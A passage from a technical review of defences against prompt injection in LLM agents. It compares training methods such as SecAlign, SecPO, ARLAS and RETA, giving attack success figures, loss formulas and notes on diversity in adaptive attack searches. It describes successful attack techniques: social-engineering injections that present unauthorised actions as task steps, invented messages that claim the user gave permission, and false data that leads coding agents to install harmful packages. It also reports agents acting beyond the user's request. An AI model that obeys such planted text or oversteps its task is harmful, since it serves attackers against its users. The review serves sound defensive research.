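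The paper's headline figure for trigger words, a rise of up to 50 points in false alarms, comes from separate filters. LakeraGuard wrongly flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of harmless prompts that contained trigger words. When Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words themselves account for only about 11 points of the rise. Deleting them cut the false alarm rate of another filter, ProtectAIv2, from 53.9% to 23.8%.

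On unfamiliar topics, the reported average accuracy over three sets of academic questions fell with both methods. For Llama, it fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. Most of these averages match the accuracy in the two-question test, so they probably show the position effect again. Accuracy on the first question is a better measure of general damage. On MMLU, it fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign for Llama, and from 45.5% to about 30% with either method for Mistral. SecAlign did not reduce first-question accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training seems to have done some general damage, but much less than the averages suggest.

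The position result is therefore the reliable one. It also explains how SecAlign could look harmless in its developers' tests, which measured answer quality one instruction at a time. It is unclear whether the result applies to Meta-SecAlign, which Li and colleagues did not test. That model's training puts planted instructions at either the start or the end of the data, so a rule based on the last position would work only half the time.

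### Judging the text instead of the action

A model that relies on a shortcut can ignore harmless text that has the suspicious feature and miss an attack that lacks it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which proposes a defence called RETA, argues that most defences share the second failure because they judge whether text looks like an attack rather than whether the agent's next action serves the user's task.

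Filters and models trained with StruQ or SecAlign accept or block the text an agent retrieves based on features such as its wording or structure, without considering the user's task. The attacker controls that text, so they can change those features while keeping the same goal. A filter makes the decision in a separate program, while StruQ and SecAlign build it into the model's weights.

If a user asks the invoice agent to summarize the morning's email, no wording in any email can make a bank transfer part of that task. An agent that checked its actions against the request would therefore refuse every version of the attack. The check is much less useful if the user asks the agent to pay outstanding invoices, because paying a supplier does serve that task.

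For trained models, the paper supports this diagnosis with an example of a successful attack. The example shows that such failures happen, but not that surface features cause most of them. The diagnosis is also consistent with the position test and with Khan and P's finding that Laya's resistance carried over to attacks with the same surface form.

The RETA paper also compared static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. For each of seven defences, it took the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. Averaged across the defences, the success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The rate rose from 4.5% to 25% against Meta-SecAlign, the only trained defence among the seven, and from 5.7% to 50% against PIGuard.

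Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The static figures cover 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them. The adaptive figures therefore cover 40, all chosen because a simple template had already succeeded against the undefended model. The worst-case figure for the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%.

A comparison within the 40 cases avoids this problem and is more favourable to Meta-SecAlign. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases without the defence and 25% with it. These rates are much lower than the 100% and 96% that Nasr and colleagues found, most likely because the attacker was weaker. The most successful search had 200 attempts per case instead of 800, and it failed on many cases where a simple template had already worked. Against an attacker of this strength, training on templates still more than halves the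 success rate.

### Whether the tests favour the attacker

Developers can object that nobody attacks a real company under these conditions, and the researchers concede some of this. *SecAlign* says that real attackers typically lack access to a model's weights. *SecPO* says that assuming the attacker knows the user's prompt and the surrounding data favours the attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take.

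The objection is strongest for StruQ because the attack on it used the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's target text, which an outsider rarely sees. The search against Meta-SecAlign relied on the model's responses and tool calls, but most fraudsters see less than that. Someone who emails a company's agent, for example, may see only a reply or nothing at all.

Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like and then send a single email. But they can't copy the target company's instructions, tools and other mail. Nasr and colleagues ran a separate search for each scenario, so their results don't show how often an injection would work in a setting the attacker had to guess.

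The number of tries also matters, as it did with Laya. In each contest challenge with published figures, at most 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. But at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, some using Meta-SecAlign, that the contest shared with the automated search.

So 96% is not a forecast of how many real attacks would succeed. Meta-SecAlign's drop from 35% to 5% is useful protection against a fraudster who sends everyone the same text.

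The SecAlign paper said that training on simple templates protected a model against attacks nobody had thought of yet. An injection that works is evidence against this however the attacker found it, because the model followed the instruction. For Meta-SecAlign, such injections existed in nearly every scenario tested, and a successful search typically found one within 37 queries, compared with 14 for the undefended model. How the attacker found the injections also has no bearing on the position test, because the trained models dropped those questions with no attacker present.

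## Training on attacks searched for against the model itself

Meta-SecAlign's training did not include the attack search that defeated it. Adversarial training in the strict sense runs such a search during training and trains the model on the attacks it finds. This method has produced the best evidence so far that resistance can extend well beyond the training attacks, though only for agents that are told in advance which text to distrust.

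### An attacker inside the training loop

The standard formula comes from work on image classifiers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote the goal of training as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- x is an input and y the right answer. E averages over the training examples.
- δ is a change that the attacker makes to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
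- L is the loss, which is high when the model gets the answer wrong.

In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer part, the defender adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. Training has to alternate between the two because each update can make the old attacks useless and open up new ones.

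If the loss is close to zero for the worst change in S, no attack in S works, but this guarantees nothing about attacks outside S. Mądry and colleagues included only small changes to pixels in S. For the invoice agent, S would have to contain every email a fraudster might write, and no search can cover them all.

The search also takes much less computation for images. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can compute how the loss responds to a small change in each one and then shift them all in the harmful direction. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, and there are V^m possible strings of m tokens from a vocabulary of V. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues counted about 2,570 passes through the model for each GCG attack, the kind that R2D2 trains on. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 takes more than 100 GPU-hours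 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts tokens. Embeddings can be changed smoothly, so an attack takes only 20 passes. No real text produces the altered embeddings, but training on them still helped against jailbreaks written as text. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a comparable model trained on embedding attacks.

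Chen and colleagues tried the same shortcut against prompt injection for *SecPO*, but it didn't work. In six set-ups on Llama-3.1-8B, static injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after Meta-SecAlign's ordinary training, so the team went back to searching for attack text.

### A reference that ignores the injection

The weakness of Meta-SecAlign's loss, DPO, lies in its comparison with an undefended copy of the model. To see why this matters, let g measure how strongly a model prefers the right response y_w to the attacker's response y_l:

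g = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

The DPO loss then simplifies to

L = −log σ( β (g_trained − g_reference) )

The model gets a low loss when it prefers the right response more strongly than the reference model, an undefended copy of it, does. In DPO, both models read the input with the planted instruction in it. The reference model often follows that instruction, so its preference for the right response is easy to exceed.

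Suppose, with invented numbers, that the undefended copy makes the attacker's response e^20 times more probable than the right one, so its g is −20. With β at 0.1, a trained model that gives the two responses equal probability, so that its g is 0, already has a loss of only 0.13. Training then does little more to change the model, although it might still do what the attacker wants. Using the undefended copy as a reference is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, but it also keeps the model close to insecure behaviour.

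Chen and colleagues asked what the ideal reference would be. It would answer clean inputs exactly as the undefended model does, and it would answer attacked inputs as if the injection weren't there. Nobody has such a model, but the two conditions together give its output:

π_ideal(y | x_attacked) = π_ideal(y | x_clean) = π_undefended(y | x_clean)

The developer can compute the last term, because in training the developer planted the instruction and still has the clean input. SecPO therefore shows the attacked input to the model in training and the clean input to the frozen copy:

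L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_attacked) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_attacked) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] )

If the copy makes the right response e^30 times more probable on the clean input, the undecided model's loss is 3.05 instead of 0.13, and the update is about eight times as large. For any single example, the update differs from DPO's only in size, not direction. It grows most where the injection had the largest effect on the undefended model.

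On identical data without searched attacks, DPO lowered the log-probability of the attacker's response to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700. Xhonneux and colleagues had already kept the attack out of the reference model's input in a jailbreak defence, because they found training unstable otherwise.

### 240 attempts per example

Chen and colleagues generate the training attacks with PAIR, a method of searching for jailbreaks that they adapted to injections. Each example begins as it does for Meta-SecAlign. Eight searches then start from different templates in a pool that includes authority claims, urgency and role play. In each of 30 rounds, every search tries one injection on the current model. A judge model scores the result from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements, and an attacking model writes the next version. The best of the 240 attempts becomes the training example, whether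 or not it succeeded.

The searches for all 19,157 examples come to about 4.6 million attempts. Chen and colleagues ran the searches for each batch in parallel, and training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. After step 30 of roughly 75, the search rarely found an injection that worked.

The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did not go through this loop. Chen and colleagues instead trained it on the injections saved from the Llama run, which took 7 hours on eight GPUs. All of SecPO's results on agent tasks therefore come from a model trained on a fixed set of strong attacks.

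### Other attacks and other tasks

Chen and colleagues tested against three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training: Nasr and colleagues' genetic search, which builds new injections from the best ones found so far; TAP; and PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The agent tasks were also new, since training used only single instructions with no tool calls.

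AgentDyn tests agents on tasks where they must read data to decide what to do next. The 1,838 cases from DTaP use fixed but strong injections in areas such as medicine, finance and customer service. The Meta-SecAlign column shows the same base models after Meta-SecAlign's training, to make the comparison fair.

| Test | Base model | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, genetic search, ASR@800 | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
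| Instructions, TAP, ASR@800 | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Instructions, PISmith, ASR@10 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Instructions, genetic search, ASR@800 | Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Instructions, TAP, ASR@800 | Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Instructions, PISmith, ASR@10 | Qwen3.6-27B | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, static | Qwen3.6-27B | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
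| AgentDojo, genetic search, ASR@800 | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn, static | Qwen3.6-27B | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| DTaP, all cases | Qwen3.6-27B | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP, injections close to the user's task | Qwen3.6-27B | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |

The adaptive AgentDojo test has only 80 cases, so the 8.8% attack success rate represents seven successful attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 17.2%. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 63 of the 80 cases, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

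Over-refusal doesn't explain it either. On AgentDojo, SecPO's model completed 90.7% of tasks without an attack, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model. On AgentDyn, both completed 71.7%. In one AgentDyn task, the agent must look up the rating of shoes the user has just bought and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. SecPO's model found a rating of 3.2 in the shop's data and bought a better pair within budget, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore outside text.

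The 481 DTaP cases with injections close to the user's task are a harder test than StruQ's random pairings of unrelated tasks, because a model that only checked whether an instruction was on topic would have trouble spotting the injections. In one case, the user asks for a diagnosis and the injection asks for a wrong but plausible one. Meta-SecAlign's model gave the wrong diagnosis, while SecPO's gave the right one.

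The test attacks had very different goals and settings from the training attacks, but their techniques probably differed less. The planted tasks in training were harmless, such as making an anagram, while the test attacks were meant to make the agent send private data to strangers or refund other customers' orders. TAP is a branching relative of PAIR, whose starting templates already included authority claims and urgency, so TAP could easily find the same techniques.

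Two other tests changed the form of the attack. With SecPO's loss on Llama, training on searched attacks instead of template attacks cut GCG's success rate from 15.4% to 5.8%, even though GCG produces unreadable strings and PAIR produces prose. The same change raised the success rate of an attack that imitates the markers between sections from 6.0% to 10.6%. Attackers who wrote instructions on top of images never succeeded against SecPO's Qwen model in up to 1,600 attempts per case, but they succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the goal. Neither model had been trained on attacks in images.

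A simple rule not to obey instructions in the untrusted section would explain most of this. A model that had learned it would treat a planted request for an anagram much like a planted request for a false diagnosis. Laya's resistance also followed a feature that attacks shared, but SecPO's model seems to have learned a far more useful one.

### How much came from the loss

Chen and colleagues also trained models on the searched attacks with the old DPO loss, which allows a partial separation of the two changes.

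| Attack | Base model | DPO, template attacks | DPO, searched attacks | SecPO, searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Genetic search | Qwen3.6-27B | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | Qwen3.6-27B | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | Qwen3.6-27B | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

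Training on better attacks lowered attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On Llama, most of the reduction came from the better attacks. On Qwen, the genetic search still succeeded in 60.9% of cases until the loss was changed too. The difference between Llama and Qwen is only weak evidence that attacks work less well in training when the search ran against a different model, because the two models also differ in size and PISmith's result points the other way.

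Chen and colleagues don't report how well SecPO's loss works against these three attackers when combined with template attacks, so it is unclear how much the loss would help on its own. They did test the effect of the searched attacks separately, using a related training method called SecOPD and changing only the injections, from the original ones to the searched ones. The genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and DTaP's fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

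### Injections that look like part of the job

Chen and colleagues examined the seven AgentDojo attacks and 140 DTaP attacks that still succeeded against SecPO's Qwen model. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and a project's README file listed extra, insecure code as a requirement for passing the tests. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote the insecure code.

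In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only for that would notice nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues describe these patterns as social engineering. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the same method to train models to resist fraud, because the attacks that still work after training with a harder search for commands are the ones that least resemble commands. These attacks are expensive to find, though. On AgentDojo, a successful search cost an average of $34.90 against SecPO's model and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign's.

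An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. A false bug report could lead a coding agent to conclude that a harmful package will fix the bug, and so to install it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues report that false data of this general kind made real products misbehave, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A rule against obeying planted instructions does not apply in such cases.

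### Training the attacker as well

PAIR's attacking model stays the same throughout SecPO's training. ARLAS, a method from October 2025, trains the attacker too. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues set two language models against each other on simulated web pages. At every step, the attacker adds an injection to the page and the agent chooses an action. The agent holds invented private details, such as a password, which the attacker tries to extract. Both models receive a reward at the end:

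| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

An agent that refuses everything scores as badly as one that leaks, so the reward discourages over-refusal.

The two models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, then improve by reinforcement learning. An agent trained against only the latest attacker might forget how to resist earlier attacks, which the attacker could then reuse. ARLAS therefore draws the agent's opponent at random from all earlier versions of the attacker, while the attacker always trains against the latest agent.

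On unseen web tasks, the finished Gemma 3 12B agent resisted every attacker in the comparison better than the rival agents did. An agent trained only to complete tasks was as vulnerable as the original model. Wang and colleagues then tested the agents on AgentDojo, with different tasks and attacks:

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
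| ARLAS, latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Attacks from an attacker that doesn't learn | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Tasks only, no attacks | 8.0% | 21.4% |

On Qwen3 14B, ARLAS lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 1.6% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against all earlier attackers is critical for protection to carry over to new settings, but SPAG did equally well without it.

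The low starting rates left little room for improvement, and an agent that completes only a quarter of its own tasks may be too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. ARLAS also trained against only one kind of harm, and its agents read the task and the web page in the same message. SecPO's separate sections may have made the general rule easier to learn, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

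A later version of the idea did better, with help from stronger models. In *CoER* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained an attacker and an agent together, both starting from Qwen3.5-9B, with each facing earlier versions of the other. They then ran the trained attackers against two stronger models and trained the agent to imitate the episodes in which those models stayed safe and finished the task.

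| Test | Before training | After joint training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks, same seven domains as training | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| AgentLAB, adaptive attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| InjecAgent, stronger static attacks | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

After joint training alone, a quarter of the adaptive attacks still worked. Imitation almost eliminated them, but it barely changed the result on AgentLAB, where a different model wrote the attacks. AgentLAB also has different tasks, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the difference. The 14.1% on AgentLAB is still a better guide to what an unfamiliar attacker could do than the 0.2% on the adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker built on another base model might expose weaknesses that theirs missed.

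### When the agent has to decide whom to trust

SecPO labels untrusted text the same way Meta-SecAlign does, so the labels can't explain why SecPO does better. But the labels narrow the problem. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent has to work out from context which text to trust, and cases where it should follow an instruction in the data because it fits the user's request.

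In some DTaP tests, an attacker adds text to the end of a tool's description, and the model receives that text in the section labelled untrusted. To label it that way, a real developer would have to realise beforehand that outsiders could alter tool descriptions.

For the invoice agent, even perfect labels settle very little, because an honest supplier's email and a fraudster's carry the same one.

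Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested a related judgement in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, using 4,200 pairs of office emails. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the ordinary ones. Its Meta-SecAlign version replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively.

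So the false claims made little difference. Both models usually went beyond what the user had asked for, and the defended model did so more often. The reason is unclear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not test SecPO, and their system prompt allowed the assistant to act on verifiable company policy, which made the task less clear-cut than ignoring a planted command. But the result shows that training against injections can leave a model worse at staying within the user's request.

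False claims mattered much more once an attacker could revise them. The original emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases, while an attacking model with up to 45 attempts per case succeeded in 96.7%. It most often did so by inventing an earlier message in which the user had given permission. The agent then treated the sender's claim as the user's own instruction.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose an honest email and a fraudulent one give the agent exactly the same evidence. The agent must then act with the same probability, p, in both cases:

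P(falls for the fraud) + P(refuses the honest request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Training can change p, but the two error rates still add up to 1. The argument doesn't prove that such pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check. A phone call to the number on file would give the agent different evidence in the two cases, and training could teach it to make that call. But SecPO's training examples only teach a model to ignore the planted request.

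## Whether more varied training attacks help more than a larger number

The evidence so far favours variety over number, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, because the main comparisons for prompt injection changed several things at once. Many attack generators learn from their own successes and tend to produce thousands of versions of a few techniques. An agent trained on these attacks might resist new wording but still fall for a new technique. Chen and colleagues gave SecPO's training attacks some variety by starting each search from several templates.

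### How a successful attacker becomes repetitive

RL-Hammer and PISmith both use reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes injections. For each task, the attacking model writes a group of injections, and a program tries each one on the defended model. An injection earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The training method, GRPO, then compares each injection with the rest of its group:

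A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an injection more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative.

If one of eight injections works, it gets an A of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The next group will then contain more text like the successful injection, and more of it will work. The reward never favours finding a second trick. Once all eight injections work, every A is zero and training no longer changes the attacker, even if they all use the same trick.

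Against a strong defence, an attacker's attempts can begin to narrow before it has found an effective attack. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how plain GRPO reinforces details of the few injections that happen to succeed. The attacker's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, then collapses, and the attacker stops exploring. Against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, an attacker trained this way succeeded on only 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks.

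PISmith adds two corrections. It gives the attacker a bonus for entropy whenever entropy falls below a set level, and it counts rare successes up to about five times as much in the update. With both, the success rate rose to 87%, compared with 9% without the entropy bonus and 57% without the extra weight. These corrections make the attacker much stronger, but neither rewards a new technique. The entropy bonus keeps the wording random, and the extra weight pushes the attacker further towards whatever has already worked.

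Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that RL-Hammer usually settles on one pattern for all goals. In one run, the attacker learned to put the same kind of polite sentences before and after any request. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could reuse those sentences as a template without the attacking model.

Runs with different random seeds produced different patterns, though, so a developer could get some variety by training several attackers. Training against several target models might also help. An RL-Hammer attacker trained partly against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time against that model, but 14% against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign and 1% against GPT-5. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's attack generator, also reports that attacks found against one defender do not always work on others.

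### Why differences in wording are a poor measure

The obvious fix is to reward the attacker for writing injections that differ from one another. Wen and colleagues tried this with several measures of similarity. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, while embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The team also asked a language model to judge how alike the injections were. In this table, a lower similarity score means more apparent variety.

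| Variety reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Model's judgement | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Model's judgement | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved its own score while barely reducing attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they found that the strategy hadn't changed. The attacker lowered BLEU by varying its capital letters and word choice, and lowered embedding similarity by putting an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. Adding the question also cut the language model's similarity score from 0.96 to 0.01.

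Training on these injections exposes a defender to a lot of new text but very little new information about how attacks work. Of the four levels of novelty, the measures reward level 2, while the developer wants level 3.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked the narrowing of attacks during training. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker tried to jailbreak a much smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, and was rewarded only for success. In every round, the attacker trained twice, and the defender trained once on the attacks that had worked.

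Tava measured how much of its original variety the attacker kept:

ADR = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained)

ADR stands for attack diversity retention. For each harmful request b, d_b is the average embedding distance between the attacks the model writes for it. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training.

After 12 rounds, ADR was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. The share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. ADR may have fallen partly because the attacks got longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Corrected for length, ADR was about 0.7.

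The mix of techniques changed much more. Framing the request as fiction or as a hypothetical accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Claims of authority, which fraudsters commonly use, fell from 0.7% to zero. The defender was training on successful attacks throughout, so such training does not necessarily force the attacker to find new techniques.

Embedding distance mostly didn't reflect how the three runs differed. At the last update, fictional framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, yet their ADRs were 0.64 and 0.62. The technique labels came from an automatic comparison with seven short descriptions, so the exact shares are uncertain. Tava didn't test the defender on held-out attacks, so it is unknown how much the narrowing harmed the defender.

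An automated attack search can have a higher success rate and still find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* cites results from ASPIRE, another automated attack tool. A search that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

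In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, the same three institutions as the team behind RETA, compared two attack collections by training a defender on each. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results. The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of working attacks. They tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen and reported the worst result for each copy.

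| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard test cases lost after training | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith produced two-thirds more working attacks and the worse defence, with an ASR of 47.5% against 27.5%. But 40 cases is a small test. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of

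0.20 ± 1.96 √(0.475 × 0.525/40 + 0.275 × 0.725/40) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.21

The interval runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so the data are barely compatible with no difference. The interval is rough because both models faced the same 40 cases and each figure is the worst of three attacks.

The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the larger collection were equally likely to produce the better or worse defence in each set-up, there would be a 31% chance of it producing the worse one in at least three of the four.

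The team attributes the gap at least partly to repetition. By its measure, both collections stopped adding much that was new early in training, so most of the later attacks were new versions of old ones. That is plausible, but the collections differed in more than size and repetition. PISmith's collection, the larger one, covered about 385 of the practice tasks, while RL-Hammer's covered about 187. Because the larger collection also had more variety in its tasks, if variety explains the result, it must be variety of technique. The attacks may also have differed in strength or style in ways that affected the training.

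The number of successful attacks in a training set is probably a poor measure of its quality. If a developer reports training on thousands of working attacks, those attacks could use thousands of different tricks or only a handful.

### When training on narrow attacks seems to backfire

An experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the paper that proposes RETA, appears to show that training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to new ones. The team trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus RL-Hammer attacks that clustered on two templates. On an unseen attack family named after the InjecAgent benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* cites this result as evidence of the harm.

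The percentages correspond to 108 and 129 successes, each out of 420 cases. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rise is about −1 to 11 points, so the rise could be chance. The comparison also seems to be with the undefended model. If so, it shows that the training set as a whole failed to help against this family, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the RL-Hammer attacks.

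Across all five held-out families, average ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. ASR rose by 5 points in one family, so it must have fallen by about 18 points on average in the other four. Two of those four were the templates on which the RL-Hammer attacks had clustered, so they were no longer new to the defender. An attack search can rediscover a family that was left out of its starting material and so bring it into training.

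The result is still consistent with resistance depending on which attacks the training covered, but it is weak evidence that narrow training makes an agent more vulnerable. The clearer harm was to ordinary work, where benign utility fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

### Rewarding a new technique

RETA tries to reward the attacker for finding a new technique but not for rewording an old one. A language model first writes a short explanation of each injection's strategy, such as "pretends that the user's task is finished". All later comparisons use these explanations, so changing the capitalization or adding an irrelevant question should make little difference.

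The system then checks whether known strategies can account for the new one. It keeps a dictionary of basic strategies, each stored as an embedding, and looks for a small combination of them that comes close to the new explanation:

min_z ½ ‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

- x is the embedding of the new explanation.
- V holds the embeddings of the basic strategies.
- z says how much of each basic strategy to use.
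- λ penalises the use of many strategies at once.

A language model reads the strategies that this step selects and scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain the injection. The variety reward is

r = 1 − (score − 1)/4

A familiar trick that scores 5 earns no bonus, while a trick that scores 2 earns a bonus of 0.75. After every 50 training steps, the system adds successful but poorly explained strategies to its archive and rebuilds the dictionary. A trick that was new in one period therefore earns less in the next, which pushes the attacker to try different ones.

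PIPETTE, the system that the three universities built in the November study, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attack generator an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. Google DeepMind also rewards new techniques when it trains its own attack generator, according to *AutoPI*.

Rewards for variety can be hard to tune. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity term to the reward could help overall but made training collapse under some settings, including the one that had worked best without the term.

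The RETA team tested its reward directly by training attackers with and without it. They divided each run into five phases, trained a new defender on each phase's attacks, and tested that defender on ChatInject, a held-out attack family.

| Attacker's reward | ASR after first phase | ASR after last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 20% | 25% |
| Success and new techniques | 50% | 20% |

The defenders improved greatly over the run with the variety reward and got slightly worse over the run without it. The attacks also moved further from a fixed set of known strategies with the reward and closer to them without it. But the final defenders differ by only 5 points, and the best one is no better than the first defender from the run without the reward. Much of the improvement in the run with the reward was recovery from a bad start. With only one run of each kind, the experiment supports the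 team's explanation only weakly.

### Training the agent to check its own actions

Both systems also change the defender's training. Before each action, RETA's agent must write a short rationale that identifies any attempt in the latest data to redirect the agent and explains how the planned action follows from the user's request alone. A judge model scores this rationale.

The agent also earns separate rewards for not doing the attacker's task and for finishing the user's task. These two count for more than the reward for its reasoning, so that an agent can't do well by describing an attack correctly and then carrying it out. An agent that stops whenever it sees something suspicious also loses reward.

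The RETA team trained on shopping, coding and daily-life tasks and tested on AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The results for adaptive attacks are averages across six attack methods, each run on 40 cases.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive ASR | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, held-out static ASR | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, user tasks completed under adaptive attack | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
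| Qwen3-4B, benign utility | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive ASR | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, held-out static ASR | 13.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user tasks completed under adaptive attack | 47.1% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign utility | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

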